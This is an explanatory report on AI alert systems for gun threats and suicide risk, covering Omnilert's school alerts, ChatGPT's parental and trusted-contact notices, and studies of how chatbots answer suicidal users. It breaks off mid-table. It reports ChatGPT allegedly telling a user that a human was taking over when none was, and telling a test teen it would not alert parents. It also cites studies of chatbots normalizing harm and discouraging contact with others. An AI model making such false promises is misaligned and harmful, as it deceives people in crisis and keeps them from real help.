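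The simplest fix is to show everyone the same alert status on the image itself. If the principal opened the alert ten minutes after the cancellation, a large "canceled" label across the video would have been hard to miss. The label would also have appeared in the screenshot and reached the resource officer. The inspector general recommended that staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages so that everyone sees alerts in the same format. Using the app would help if the label stays visible when the user zooms in.

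A label can't help someone who opened the alert before the cancellation and has already closed it. The system could require those people to confirm that they saw the cancellation, and it could list anyone who hasn't so that safety staff can phone them.

Sending alerts to fewer people would help too. Fifteen people received the Kenwood alert, five from the school system and ten from the police department. If each has an independent 5% chance of missing a cancellation, the chance that at least one misses it is 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or 54%. With five recipients, it would be 23%. Most people who miss a cancellation won't call the police, but the district has received thousands of alerts since 2023, so even a rare combination of mistakes will eventually occur.

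The last safeguard is the dispatcher. *Omnilert Litigation*, a page by the Lawyers' Committee, the civil rights group that represents the students, recommends that the dispatch system log cancellations automatically and that dispatchers check an alert's status before sending officers. Officers should also know when a call came from an AI alert. These are probably the most valuable changes, because they still work even if everyone at the school has made a mistake.

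But a rule against calling the police without checking the alert's status needs an exception. Anyone who has seen a gun with their own eyes should call at once, and the check should apply only when the alert is the sole evidence. People who disagree with a cancellation also need a quick way to request a second review, because a mistaken cancellation could end the response to a real gun.

### The case for keeping the detector

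Omnilert acknowledged a "false positive" but said the system had responded as designed, according to the Baltimore Sun (2025). The software found a possible threat and people reviewed it. This is a fair defense of the first two minutes, but the inspector general found that how the system displayed alerts on a phone could contribute to mistakes like the principal's. After the students sued, the company said it was "truly sorry for the fear they and their families experienced".

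TMZ's *Baltimore School District Stands by A.I. Gun Detection System After Doritos Mix-Up* (2026) reports that the district still supports the system. Councilman Julian Jones, who had demanded a review, said officials had shown him cases in which Omnilert helped prevent bad outcomes, but the joint statement doesn't describe them. *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?* (Carder, 2026) mentions one district whose detection system identified six real firearms. Finding even one gun before a shooting could justify many false alarms, as long as they go no further than the reviewers.

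The inspector general found that Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects that the software flagged. Fewer than 1% of the alerts it forwarded to the district required a call to police. For every 10,000 flagged objects, then, about 400 reached the district and fewer than four required a call to police.

Matthews points out that the students' complaint goes too far in treating the second figure as a false alarm rate above 99%, because some of the alerts involved replica guns or objects that deserved a closer look. Still, if the software did report 90% confidence at Kenwood, staff should not read such a score as a 90% chance that police are needed. The district's experience suggests the chance is far lower for a typical alert.

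The software can also miss a real gun. In January 2025, a student at Antioch High School in Nashville killed a 16-year-old girl and then himself. The school's Omnilert system was running but raised no alert before the shooting. The company says the gunman was not close enough to the cameras, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Legal Brief*. A survivor sued in May 2026. Better handling of alerts can't help when the system doesn't raise one, so staff can't treat the absence of an alert as a sign of safety.

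False alarms have continued. On November 7, 2025, less than three weeks after the Kenwood incident, an Omnilert alert led police to search Parkville High School in the same district. *AI alert system that mistook student's Doritos for a gun* reports that they moved students to a safe place and found no threat. The search was disruptive but much less dangerous than pointing guns at a particular student.

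Hempfield Area High School in Pennsylvania went further and switched off a different company's AI weapons detector after repeated false alarms, according to TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026). The school had agreed to help train that system, so some errors were to be expected, but a detector still in training should not be able to trigger an armed response.

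### Software that scans students' accounts

Some schools also use software such as Gaggle, which scans students' school accounts for signs of self-harm or violence. A reviewer can usually check a suspected gun against the video, but a sentence about dying may be a joke, a line from an essay or a real plan, and searching the student won't show which.

Fortune (2025) reports that Gaggle sent almost 500 alerts in four years to the school safety program in Polk County, Florida, which has more than 100,000 students. The alerts led to 72 involuntary hospitalizations, about one for every seven alerts. These were made under the Baker Act, a state law that lets authorities require a mental health evaluation of someone who poses a risk to themselves or others.

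These numbers don't measure the software's precision, because many of the other alerts may have led to a useful conversation with a counselor or parent. A hospitalization doesn't prove that an alert was right either, since the evaluation is meant to determine how much danger the person is in. The program received only about one alert every three days, so the people running it should have had time to consider each one carefully.

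Lightspeed Systems, which sells similar software, argues that monitoring helps understaffed schools "be proactive rather than punitive" by identifying early signs of bullying, self-harm, violence or abuse. Early warning is most useful if someone at the school is available to talk to the student. At night, the counselors who know the student are usually off duty, and police may be the easiest responders to reach. At Kenwood, the resource officer called the precinct because school was over, and the case passed to officers who didn't know that colleagues had already canceled the alert. A school that monitors accounts around the clock therefore needs a counselor or another trained person on call at night who can read the full message and has the authority to cancel a police visit.

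## ChatGPT's alerts to parents and trusted contacts

OpenAI sends ChatGPT's alerts to a parent, relative or friend. Unlike a school counselor who receives a flag about a student, this person usually has no training, but may know the user well and live in the same home. The company began alerting parents of teenagers in September 2025 and introduced a version for adults, called Trusted Contact, in May 2026.

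### What happens before the contact hears anything

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a process in which an adult user names one other adult in the settings, who has a week to accept. Automated monitoring then looks for conversations in which the user may be discussing self-harm in a way that suggests a serious safety concern. When it flags one, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact, encourages the user to reach out to them, and suggests ways to start the conversation. A small team of trained reviewers then examines the situation. If they decide the concern may be serious, ChatGPT sends the contact a short notice by email, by text message or in the app.

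The notice gives only the general reason for concern and a link to expert advice on sensitive conversations. It contains no details or transcripts of the chat.

OpenAI's help page *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* describes a narrower trigger than the May announcement, suicide instead of self-harm. If reviewers follow that wording literally, someone who injures themselves without wanting to die no longer qualifies for an alert. The feature also doesn't cover shared workspaces such as company and university accounts. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) reported in September that it didn't yet work in voice conversations.

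The warning to the user always comes before human review. According to the help page, a user who sees no warning can assume that no reviewer will read the conversation for this purpose and that the contact won't hear about it. This is more open than Facebook's process, in which people learned that someone had flagged their post only after a reviewer decided they might be at risk.

The warning also lets the user close the handoff gap without OpenAI by messaging a friend right away, before a reviewer has finished with the case. But a user who doesn't want the friend to know may stop typing or remove the contact, which the settings allow at any time.

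OpenAI writes that it strives to review these notifications in under one hour, but the announcement gives no measured times. The target also covers only part of the delay. Suppose the software flags a conversation at 1:00 a.m., a reviewer approves the notice at 1:55, and the contact's phone is on silent until 7:00. OpenAI has met its target, but the contact learns of the danger six hours after the flag.

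### How the alerts to parents differ

The first alerts went to parents who had linked their account to a teenager's. According to *Vi presenterar föräldrainställningar* (2025), OpenAI's announcement on its Swedish site, a small team of trained people reviews each flag and contacts the parents if there are signs of acute distress. OpenAI acknowledged that it might sometimes raise a false alarm, but thought it better to alert a parent than "to stay silent."

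OpenAI has since added other reasons for an alert. In July 2026 it began telling parents when it bans a linked teenager's account for violent activity. In August it launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections and study features for users aged 13 to 17, and announced alerts about eating disorders. *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* also lists alerts sent when ChatGPT ends a conversation or temporarily suspends an account over concerns about violence, though not every family has these yet. Alerts about violence may go through a different review from those about self-harm and disordered eating.

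The biggest difference is who chooses the responder. An adult can pick the friend they would most want to hear from and leave out a hostile relative. A teenager can link to only one parent or guardian at a time, who receives every alert. Either can end the link, but ChatGPT notifies the parent if the teenager does, so a teenager who is afraid of that parent can't leave unnoticed.

OpenAI's description of the parental alerts also doesn't mention an advance warning like the one adults get. In one of the conversations described below, ChatGPT told a test user registered as a 16-year-old that it would not contact their parents, although alerts were on for that account. A teenager told this would have good reason to feel deceived if reviewers then sent an alert.

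### How many conversations reviewers might have to read

Using data OpenAI released in the fall of 2025, NPR estimated that more than a million people a week discuss suicide or self-harm with ChatGPT. The number may well be higher now, a year later.

If reviewers had to read one conversation for each of a million people, and each review took five minutes, the workload would be:

- Conversations per hour: 1,000,000 / 168 ≈ 5,950
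- Reviewers constantly busy: 5,950 / 12 ≈ 496
- People working 40 hours a week to fill those seats: 496 × 4.2 ≈ 2,100

That is not a small team, so OpenAI's reviewers must see only a fraction of these conversations. Many of the million are presumably not in immediate danger, and OpenAI probably has nobody to notify for most users. OpenAI told NPR that Trusted Contact had seen "good adoption" but gave no number.

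If 1% of the million have a trusted contact or a linked parent, and the software flags all of them, reviewers receive about 60 conversations an hour. By the queueing formula used earlier, six reviewers could handle that with an average wait of about three minutes, so the one-hour target is realistic in normal conditions. But if flags triple for one hour, perhaps after news of a celebrity's suicide, the six reviewers would end that hour with a backlog of 108 conversations, and the next one flagged would wait 90 minutes.

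Wider adoption would make the target harder to meet. If 10% of the million had someone to notify, OpenAI would need at least 50 reviewers on duty around the clock. It could instead raise the score at which the software flags a conversation, which would keep the queue short but miss more emergencies. OpenAI's performance against the target would look just as good, because the target covers only conversations that reach a reviewer.

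More careful review can't remove all the uncertainty either. According to Partnership on AI's *How AI Companies are Handling Suicide and Self-Harm Today*, which draws on a workshop with AI companies and clinicians, no assessment predicts suicide or self-harm well. A reviewer can confirm that a conversation sounds serious, but often can't tell whether the person is about to harm themselves.

### The Common Sense test

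The most detailed outside test is in the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (October 2026). The institute belongs to Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit that reviews technology for families. It ran more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the teen version launched on August 18 and half after, and rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18.

In one part of the work, testers tried to find the point at which a parent gets an alert. They created more than a dozen free teen accounts with no chat history and linked each to a parent account before chatting. They played four characters: a 14-year-old with suicidal thoughts and an abusive father, a 13-year-old who self-harmed, and two older girls with eating disorders. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour. All of them contained explicit disclosures, but no parent account received an alert.

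The institute received four alerts in its other tests, which ran for weeks and covered many mental health conditions:

| | Before the launch | After the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Account | Age 13, linked to a parent | A different account, age 13, linked to a parent |
| Prompts | 990 | 450 |
| Prompts that psychiatrists judged to need a crisis resource | 541 | 251 |
| Alerts | 2 | 2 |
| Delay | 3 hours and 3 days after the first crisis-level disclosure | Within an hour of testing on the topic |

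In the later test, the account produced one alert for self-harm and one for disordered eating, and both met the one-hour target. Apart from violence, these are the only subjects for which OpenAI promises alerts. The headline of Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) is misleading because it makes this result sound like a success rate of 0.4%. The 450 prompts covered many conditions, and nobody would want a separate alert for each of 251 messages.

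A more serious problem is that ChatGPT never repeated the alerts, although the testers kept raising the same subjects, so a parent who missed the first message wouldn't get another. The alerts also didn't include the time of the conversation. A parent who reads that ChatGPT "recently" detected something can't tell whether it happened ten minutes or three days ago, and might respond very differently if they knew. Adding the time would reveal almost nothing private.

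### Why the new accounts produced no alerts

The institute's explanation is that alerts depend on a history of sensitive conversations that builds up over weeks, not on how serious a single disclosure is. If so, a teenager who had used ChatGPT only for homework and then wrote about suicide for the first time would have little protection.

The institute's dates don't fit this well. One of the early alerts arrived three hours after the first crisis-level disclosure on that account. The later account's suicide alert came from a test on August 28, three days after the second round of testing began. The eating disorder alert came from a test on September 11, one day after OpenAI switched on that type of alert. Both accounts went on to have weeks of sensitive history, but probably didn't have it yet when at least two of the four alerts arrived.

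OpenAI offered a different explanation, telling the institute that accounts have to be linked for about three hours before alerts can go out. Fried (2026), in *ChatGPT for Teens isn't safe enough, Common Sense says*, reports that the company claims much of the alert testing took place before the accounts had finished linking. An OpenAI representative quoted by Tech Times UK attributed the delay to identity checks meant to avoid linking a teenager to the wrong adult. The delay applies only once, when the accounts are linked.

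The institute checked its accounts and found that some had been linked for less than three hours and others for more. It stood by its conclusion, but did not say how many were in each group. The strength of its evidence depends heavily on that number. If the system sent alerts in half of such cases, independently of one another, the chance of getting none from 13 accounts would be one in 8,192. If only four of the accounts had been linked long enough, it would be one in 16, which could easily be bad luck. OpenAI has also described the delay as "several hours" and "up to a few hours", so even a link more than three hours old may not have been ready.

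The new accounts were also on the free tier, while those that produced alerts were paid. OpenAI's description doesn't limit the alerts to paying customers, but the test can't rule out that the subscription mattered. To isolate the cause, testers would need to vary the account's age, history, subscription and time since linking one at a time.

The linking delay excuses some of the missing alerts, but it is also a weakness of the product. A worried parent may well link the accounts in the evening after a frightening conversation with their child and assume the alerts are working that night. According to the institute, OpenAI mentioned the delay on its help page only after the test. The linking screen could easily have included a message such as "Alerts will start within a few hours".

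The Youth AI Safety Institute has no obvious reason to be hostile to OpenAI. Its summary page, *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026), says that the institute takes money from industry, including companies whose products it tests, and keeps full editorial control. In OpenAI's announcement of the original parental controls, a Common Sense director called them "a good starting point." But Common Sense Media had warned in an earlier assessment that "critical gaps persist."

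### What a simulated teenager can show

Simulated accounts are good for measuring delay because testers know exactly when they made a disclosure and when the alert arrived, whereas a real parent sees only the alert. Testers can also repeat the same words on several accounts, which would be unethical with suicidal children. Even one test is enough to show that the system can miss an emergency a parent would expect it to catch, if the account had finished linking and its user wrote explicitly about suicide for an hour without an alert.

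These tests are much less useful for estimating how often the system fails real families. A tester who works through 450 prompts on a dozen conditions doesn't behave like a 13-year-old. OpenAI's reviewers may recognize some of these conversations as tests and decide not to send an alert, which would make the system look worse than it is. The tests could also make the system look better than it is, because real teenagers are often less explicit than the testers were, and the software may miss more of them.

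The test also couldn't measure precision, since none of the simulated teenagers was in danger. To find out how many alerts are false, OpenAI would have to ask the parents and contacts who received them. Even they might not know, because a teenager who denies having suicidal thoughts may be hiding them.

A test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate in November 2026 points in the same direction, but with less detail. Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026), which misnames the group, reports its finding that ChatGPT failed to notify parents in almost all cases. The article doesn't mention how many accounts the group linked or how long it waited before testing them, so OpenAI's objection could apply here as well. (The 41% in the title refers to harmful answers, not missing alerts.)

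According to the same article, Oregon sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the company endangered children and misled parents about ChatGPT's safety. The center says its earlier research is helping the state's case. If the alerts become an issue in court, the lawsuit could produce better evidence than either test, because OpenAI might have to hand over records of when it flagged conversations, reviewed them and notified parents.

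OpenAI could settle most of the dispute by publishing the median delay, the share of alerts that take longer than an hour, and the number of flags that reviewers reject. The institute recommended that OpenAI publish what triggers an alert and how long an alert should take.

### The case for telling someone the person knows

Unlike a stranger, a friend or parent can call, hear in the person's voice that something is wrong, drive over, and come back the next day. They may also know that the person is writing a novel with a suicidal character, which would explain the whole conversation. A needless call from a friend is usually much less frightening than a needless police visit, the option discussed in the section on Tumbler Ridge.

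Some people who have been suicidal want this kind of help. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention nonprofit, told NPR that members of its peer support groups had asked for a way to choose a contact in advance, while they were thinking clearly. In OpenAI's announcement, the American Psychological Association's chief executive gives the same reason for supporting the idea.

But the people who most need a contact may be the least likely to name one. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, told NPR that people seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden on others. Some have nobody to name. Partnership on AI also notes that some users prefer to talk to the chatbot and don't want it to pass them to a human.

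Others may never learn that the feature exists. When an NPR producer opened a new account in September, ChatGPT didn't mention Trusted Contact during setup, and when she asked about it, the chatbot suggested she might be thinking of another app. OpenAI told NPR that ChatGPT may suggest the feature to someone who appears suicidal. That is late, because the contact must first accept an invitation before any alert can go out. Holly Wilcox, a suicide prevention researcher at Johns Hopkins University, recommended offering it to all users before an emergency. OpenAI could do this by adding a question during setup, like the one about an emergency contact on a doctor's form.

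### When an alert could do harm

Most false alarms sent to a friend should do little harm. Even if only one alert in ten concerns a real emergency, the one that helps is worth nine awkward phone calls.

An alert does far more harm if the home is unsafe. One of the institute's simulated teenagers wrote that her father would kill her if ChatGPT contacted him. In such a family, an alert could put the child in more danger even if the software and the reviewers had judged the suicide risk correctly. Notifying a parent is the wrong default here, just as pulling over was wrong for the robotaxi with a woman trapped underneath. The conversation may already contain evidence that the home is unsafe.

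Reviewers who see that a teenager is afraid of the linked parent should not send that parent a routine alert. But the parental controls don't let families name a second adult, such as an aunt or a school counselor, to receive it instead. Allowing this would help, although an abusive parent could refuse to name anyone. The only option may then be a child protection agency or the police.

Lost trust is harder to measure. A teenager whose private conversation leads to an unwanted confrontation may stop confiding in ChatGPT, unlink the account or move to a chatbot that alerts nobody. Crisis lines run the same risk when they send police without consent. Leaving out the transcript reduces the loss of privacy, but the parent then has to begin a difficult conversation with almost no information. OpenAI could let the teenager choose what to share, such as a single sentence in their own words.

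A parent can also trust the alerts too much. If no alert comes, they may conclude that their child is fine and ask fewer questions. The students in Skitka's flight experiment could have checked their gauges, but linking the accounts doesn't let a parent read the chats. OpenAI's help page warns that the alerts aren't real-time monitoring and may not identify every concern, but a parent can easily forget that warning.

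### After the notice arrives

OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted contact* advises contacts to check in calmly, listen, and ask directly about suicide if they are worried. If they can't reach the person, they should try another method or ask someone else to check, and if they believe the danger is immediate, they should call emergency services. It assures contacts that they are not responsible for keeping the person safe. That is fair to a friend who never agreed to be on call, but it means nobody in the process has taken on that responsibility.

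OpenAI doesn't describe any requirement for the contact to confirm that they have read the notice or spoken to the user, so sending the notice doesn't close the handoff gap. The contact may be asleep or on a plane, or may mistake the notice for spam. The user knows only that ChatGPT may have notified someone, and may wait for a call that the contact never makes.

An example with invented numbers shows how much can go wrong after the review. Suppose the software flags 80% of real emergencies, and reviewers pass on 90% of those. The contact reads the notice within an hour in 60% of cases and then reaches the person in 70%. The share of emergencies in which the contact reaches the person in time is

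0.8 × 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.7 ≈ 30%

The last two steps together succeed 42% of the time. In the Sona study, clinicians who were at work eventually reached the same share of flagged people.

Perfect detection would raise the total from 30% to only 38%. Adding a second contact who responds just as often, and independently of the first, would raise it to 48%. OpenAI allows only one trusted contact per account, so allowing two could do more good than a large improvement in the detection software. It would also reveal something very private to another person, so the user should decide whether ChatGPT alerts the second contact immediately or only if the first doesn't respond.

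That second option would work like a hospital's escalation ladder, and would need a way to confirm whether the first contact has responded. A button marked "I'm contacting them now" would be enough to start with. If nobody pressed it within 15 minutes, the system could phone the contact, because a call is more likely than an email to wake someone. The institute reports that some mental health apps for teenagers already phone a parent or guardian within 15 minutes of the first explicit disclosure.

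OpenAI wrote in September 2025 that it was working on how to involve emergency services if it detected an imminent threat to life and couldn't reach a parent. To do that, it would first have to find out whether the parent had seen the alert. Pressing a button to acknowledge the alert wouldn't prove that the contact had spoken to the user, so the system would need to ask again later. It could also tell the user that the contact had seen the alert, which might persuade the user to hold on until the contact called.

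## What chatbots do with suicidal users while no human is present

OpenAI's alerts to parents and trusted contacts can take an hour to go out, and it can take much longer for anyone to reach the user. Many users have no contact the company can notify. In the meantime, the suicidal person is alone with the chatbot. Two lawsuits against OpenAI concern what ChatGPT did while users were alone with it.

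### The Raine and Shamblin lawsuits

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. Their complaint alleges that the company's monitoring software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, and that no human ever intervened. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death and has argued in court that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

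Both claims could be true. If so, the software repeatedly detected the danger while the chatbot kept repeating a measure that wasn't working. One flag can easily be a mistake, but hundreds from the same account are much less likely to all be mistakes. Counting flags per user would have been a simple way to find the people who most needed a reviewer.

Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old from Texas, died by suicide in July 2025 after an hours-long conversation with ChatGPT. His family sued that November. According to CNN's account, ChatGPT told him it was letting a trained human take over, but no human did. When he asked about such a message, it reportedly said it couldn't bring in a person itself.

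ChatGPT very likely had no human responder to transfer him to. In *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for a workshop of AI companies and clinicians, Saltz and Leibowicz (2026) knew of no company that passed conversations about suicide to direct human support. OpenAI later introduced trusted-contact alerts, but these don't bring a human into the chat.

The allegations in both cases remain unproven, and many more families have sued. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that 33 lawsuits against OpenAI are now coordinated before one judge, Ethan Schulman. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents some of the plaintiffs, announced three new suits in October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued the same week.

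A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. If it is a product, the families can win by proving that its design was defective, without proving that OpenAI was careless. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would shield the company from that stricter standard. A false promise of a human responder would be a strong candidate for a design defect.

### Why a false promise is worse than silence

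A person who believes help is coming has less reason to call a crisis line or wake a friend. The false promise can therefore keep the person from getting real help.

Let h be the chance that the user contacts somebody if the chatbot says nothing about a human. Let r be the chance that they still do so after hearing that a human is taking over, and let q be the chance that a human really comes. The promise makes human contact more likely only if

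q + (1 − q) × r > h, or q > (h − r) / (1 − r)

If h is 15% and r is 5%, the promise helps when a human comes more than 10.5% of the time. Even a very unreliable handoff could meet that threshold, but if no human ever comes (q = 0), the promise fails whenever it makes the user less likely to seek help.

This calculation leaves out what happens when nobody comes. Being left waiting may seem to confirm a suicidal person's belief that they are a burden. They may also disbelieve the next service that tells them a counselor is joining, even if one is. Crisis Text Line's automatic greeting also gives the impression that a person is already there, but a volunteer usually joins within minutes.

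Falsely promising that a human will step in might calm someone through a dangerous few minutes, but the chatbot could ask the person to stay and keep talking without making that promise.

Users also value honesty highly. In *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026) surveyed 202 US adults with recent mental health concerns who had used AI for emotional support. Participants rated the importance of seven qualities of a chatbot's replies. Honesty about uncertainty and limitations had the highest average rating, with 88% calling it very or extremely important, and emotional warmth had the lowest.

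Companies could fairly easily prevent chatbots from falsely promising that a human will step in. A language model can write "a human is taking over" simply because the sentence is plausible in a conversation about suicide. Only the software that connects the user to a human should be able to display that message, and a filter should block the model from writing it.

### What a chatbot can do instead

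Before it can do anything useful, the chatbot has to notice the danger. Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues (2026), in *Between Help and Harm*, tested five models' replies to 2,046 single messages that suggested a crisis. Several models were generally reliable when the user was explicit, but all five handled indirect or ambiguous signs poorly. Once it has noticed, the chatbot has at least six options, and most of them can be combined:

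| Option | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Show a hotline number | Nearly harmless if the flag is false | The user has to call |
| Keep a contact button on screen | Still there if the user changes their mind | The user has to press it |
| Ask about immediate danger | Helps to separate a plan from a figure of speech | The answer may reach nobody who can act |
| Continue supportive talk | The user is not left alone | May replace human help |
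| Help to write a safety plan | Still useful after the chat ends | Needs the user's cooperation |
| Refuse or end the chat | Prevents further harmful replies | Leaves the user alone |

A safety plan is a written list of warning signs, ways of coping, people to contact and steps to keep dangerous means out of reach. Saltz and Leibowicz point out that telling someone to call 988 is not a safety plan.

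*An update on our mental health work* (Jones Bell and Richardson, 2026) announced in April that Google's chatbot Gemini would show a "one-touch" panel when a conversation suggests a possible suicide or self-harm crisis. The user can call, text or chat with a hotline or open its website, and the option stays visible for the rest of the conversation. This seems to be a change of approach, because two months earlier Gemini redirected such users to crisis resources without continuing the conversation, according to Saltz and Leibowicz's summary of Google's policy.

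The button is sensible because it keeps the referral separate from the conversation. A user who isn't ready to call at 1:00 a.m. may be ready at 1:20, and the chatbot doesn't have to keep repeating the number until then. Google has not reported how many people use the button. If many do, they will instead wait for the hotlines to answer, which may be one reason Google also promised the hotlines $30 million over three years.

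### Hotline numbers that few people call

*Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 53 US adults who had turned to AI in a mental health crisis. None reported contacting a helpline afterward, even when the chatbot kept recommending it. One person, frustrated by the repeated recommendations, went to sleep instead.

Showing the phone number is still worthwhile despite that result, but it isn't enough on its own. If 3% of such people call, a sample of 53 still has a 20% chance of including no callers. OpenAI estimated in October 2025, in a figure that Ajmani and colleagues cite, that 0.15% of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. That is more than a million people a week, and 3% of a million would be 30,000 callers.

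A short exercise may persuade more people to use crisis services. Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock (2019) ran a randomized trial on Koko, an online peer support service, with users whose posts the software had flagged as signs of a crisis. Everyone received referrals to crisis services, and one group also received a brief automated exercise that addressed their reasons for not using those services. Common reasons were that people just wanted to chat or that their thoughts were too intense.

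Several hours later, people in the exercise group were 23% more likely to report using a crisis service. Only 41% of participants answered the follow-up, and those who felt worst may have been the least likely to reply. But random assignment makes this better evidence than most chatbot research. If the same effect applied to the 30,000 callers in the example, it would add 6,900 a week.

Ajmani and colleagues describe another exercise, which Dobias and colleagues placed on the social network Tumblr. Users saw it when they searched for terms such as "suicide" or "self-harm", and it reduced self-hatred. It could help someone who would never call a hotline, though that person may still be in danger afterward.

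Suggesting contact with a friend may work better than suggesting contact with a professional. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, people whose chatbot had suggested a friend, relative or peer had about twice the odds of contacting someone they trusted. Suggestions of professional or crisis support had no detectable link with contacting a professional. The survey can't show whether the suggestions caused these results. A chatbot may be more likely to suggest a friend to someone who has already mentioned one, and that person may have been more likely to call a friend anyway.

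### What users want

Varadarajan and colleagues also asked participants to rank six possible replies to a person who says they are thinking about killing themselves and partly want to do it. The most popular reply acknowledged the person's feelings and then showed standard crisis resources. Participants disagreed about immediately connecting the person to a human, which 21.8% ranked first and 24.8% ranked last. If people had ranked the replies at random, each figure would have been about 16.7%, so this option drew unusually strong support and opposition.

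Three of the six replies offered resources or a handoff, and the other three continued the conversation or adapted it to the person. The researchers calculated a preference score by subtracting the average rank of the first three from that of the other three. The score ranges from −3 to +3, and a positive score means the person preferred resources or a handoff.

| Participants | Average score |
|---|---|
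| No suicidal thoughts in the past year | +1.30 |
| Any suicidal thoughts in the past year | +0.54 |
| Two or more signs of high risk | +0.07 |

People at the highest risk therefore had the weakest preference for referral. As a group, they were almost exactly neutral (+0.07) rather than opposed to it, so this result doesn't justify a company's decision to stop offering referrals.

Their reasons for turning to AI help explain the reluctance. The most common was not wanting to burden or worry anyone (62%), and 21% feared what might happen if they told a professional. One participant worried that being hospitalized would leave nobody to look after a husband with Alzheimer's disease. An instant connection to a counselor does not address that fear and may increase it. The chatbot could first explain who would answer, what they would ask and when they might send someone. This explanation has to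 be accurate, since some crisis services do send police without consent.

The ranking question was hypothetical, and what people prefer may differ from what keeps them safe. Someone who ranks human contact last may be grateful for it in a crisis or may close the app as soon as it is offered, and the survey doesn't show which is more common.

### After the user says no

Companies should plan for users declining a referral as a normal case. For *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots in September 2026. In each, a simulated user began by disclosing suicidal thoughts. Whenever the chatbot recommended outside help, the user declined, up to ten times, and then changed the subject to medieval history.

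Across all 17 chatbots, the first reply recommended outside help in 99.7% of conversations and nearly always named a specific service. The chatbots differed widely from one another after the user first refused help. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped recommending it at once, while Gemini 3.7 Flash continued through an average of 9.94 out of ten refusals. Eight of the 17 stopped after one refusal in at least half of their conversations.

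Repeating a referral more persistently isn't necessarily better. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept repeating its referral, but asked about the user's safety in only 0.7% of its replies after the change of subject. The four Claude models asked about safety in nearly every reply after a refusal but rarely recommended outside help. GPT-5.6 Luna came closest to doing both, repeating its referral through 8.17 refusals on average and asking about safety in 91% of its replies after the change of subject.

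Of 8,818 chatbot replies that urged outside help after a user refused, only 173 (2%) asked what stood in the way. Yet asking this is close to what the Koko exercise did, and that exercise has some of the best evidence behind it.

Chatbots that gave up sooner were also much more likely to present themselves as the user's support. When a user declined help and asked to keep talking, Claude Opus 5 replied, "Okay. I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere," and also asked about the user's safety. This response is kinder than repeating a phone number and much less misleading than a false handoff, but it could still encourage the user to rely on a chatbot that can't call an ambulance.

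The chatbots responded to the level of danger, though less than one might hope. When the user expressed an intention to act, the chatbots persisted with the referral through only 1.26 more refusals than when the user expressed a passive wish to be dead, but they were far more likely to return to it after the change of subject. Nepal and colleagues tested two versions of the same chatbot in five cases, and the newer version persisted less in all five, so an update isn't necessarily safer.

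The test has two important limits. Its script left out the ways real people explain their refusals, hesitate and change their minds. The researchers also connected directly to the models, without the instructions and safety features that companies add to their apps, so a permanent contact button like Gemini's would not have appeared.

### Should the chatbot keep talking?

The case for continuing the conversation is that the person has already reached out, if only to a machine. Saltz and Leibowicz argue that ending it may itself do harm by abandoning someone in a crisis. Human counselors stay on the line for the same reason.

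Some people seem to get through a crisis this way. In the survey by Ajmani and colleagues, 60% took a positive step after talking to the AI: 22% used a coping technique it had suggested, 20% sought professional care and 18% talked to someone they knew. Another 16% went to sleep, which suggests that the immediate danger had eased. One respondent called the chatbot a "life-saving bridge" until they could phone their therapist in the morning.

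These figures probably make chatbots look better than they are. The survey recruited people through a mental health charity's website and newsletter, and 79% were satisfied with their conversation. Only four of the 53 had turned to the AI while actively suicidal. Anyone who died after such a conversation could not take part. The survey also had no comparison group, so it can't show how many would have taken the same steps without a chatbot.

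Continuing the conversation may replace human help or make the danger worse. In the larger survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, 54% of participants had seen a chatbot normalize harmful behavior, discourage them from talking to others or reinforce an unfounded belief. The share was 44% among people without active suicidal thoughts in the past year, 67% among those with them, and 90% among the 21 who had been in a psychiatric hospital. People with suicidal thoughts reported about as much benefit from AI as other participants, but more harm.

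That pattern means a high average satisfaction score could hide serious failures among the users most at risk. It doesn't prove that chatbots made anyone suicidal, because people in greater distress may raise subjects that chatbots handle badly, or may remember bad replies more clearly. About 16% of participants said AI was their only support, and 70% of that group had had suicidal thoughts in the past year. If the chatbot simply stops talking to them, these users may lose that support.

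### Companion apps and the quality of the conversation

Whether it helps a suicidal user to keep talking depends heavily on the chatbot. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) compared companion apps, which users treat as friends or partners, with general chatbots. A language model played six suicidal characters, from a teenager to an elderly widow. Each character had suicidal thoughts in one version and an explicit plan in another. The 960 conversations each lasted 20 turns, and another model, GPT-5.4, counted the chatbots' harmful behaviors, such as encouraging a plan or discouraging contact with other people.

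| Chatbot | Harmful behaviors per conversation, suicidal thoughts | Harmful behaviors per conversation, explicit plan | Conversations with five or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI, "therapist" | 12.2 | 17.9 | 93% |
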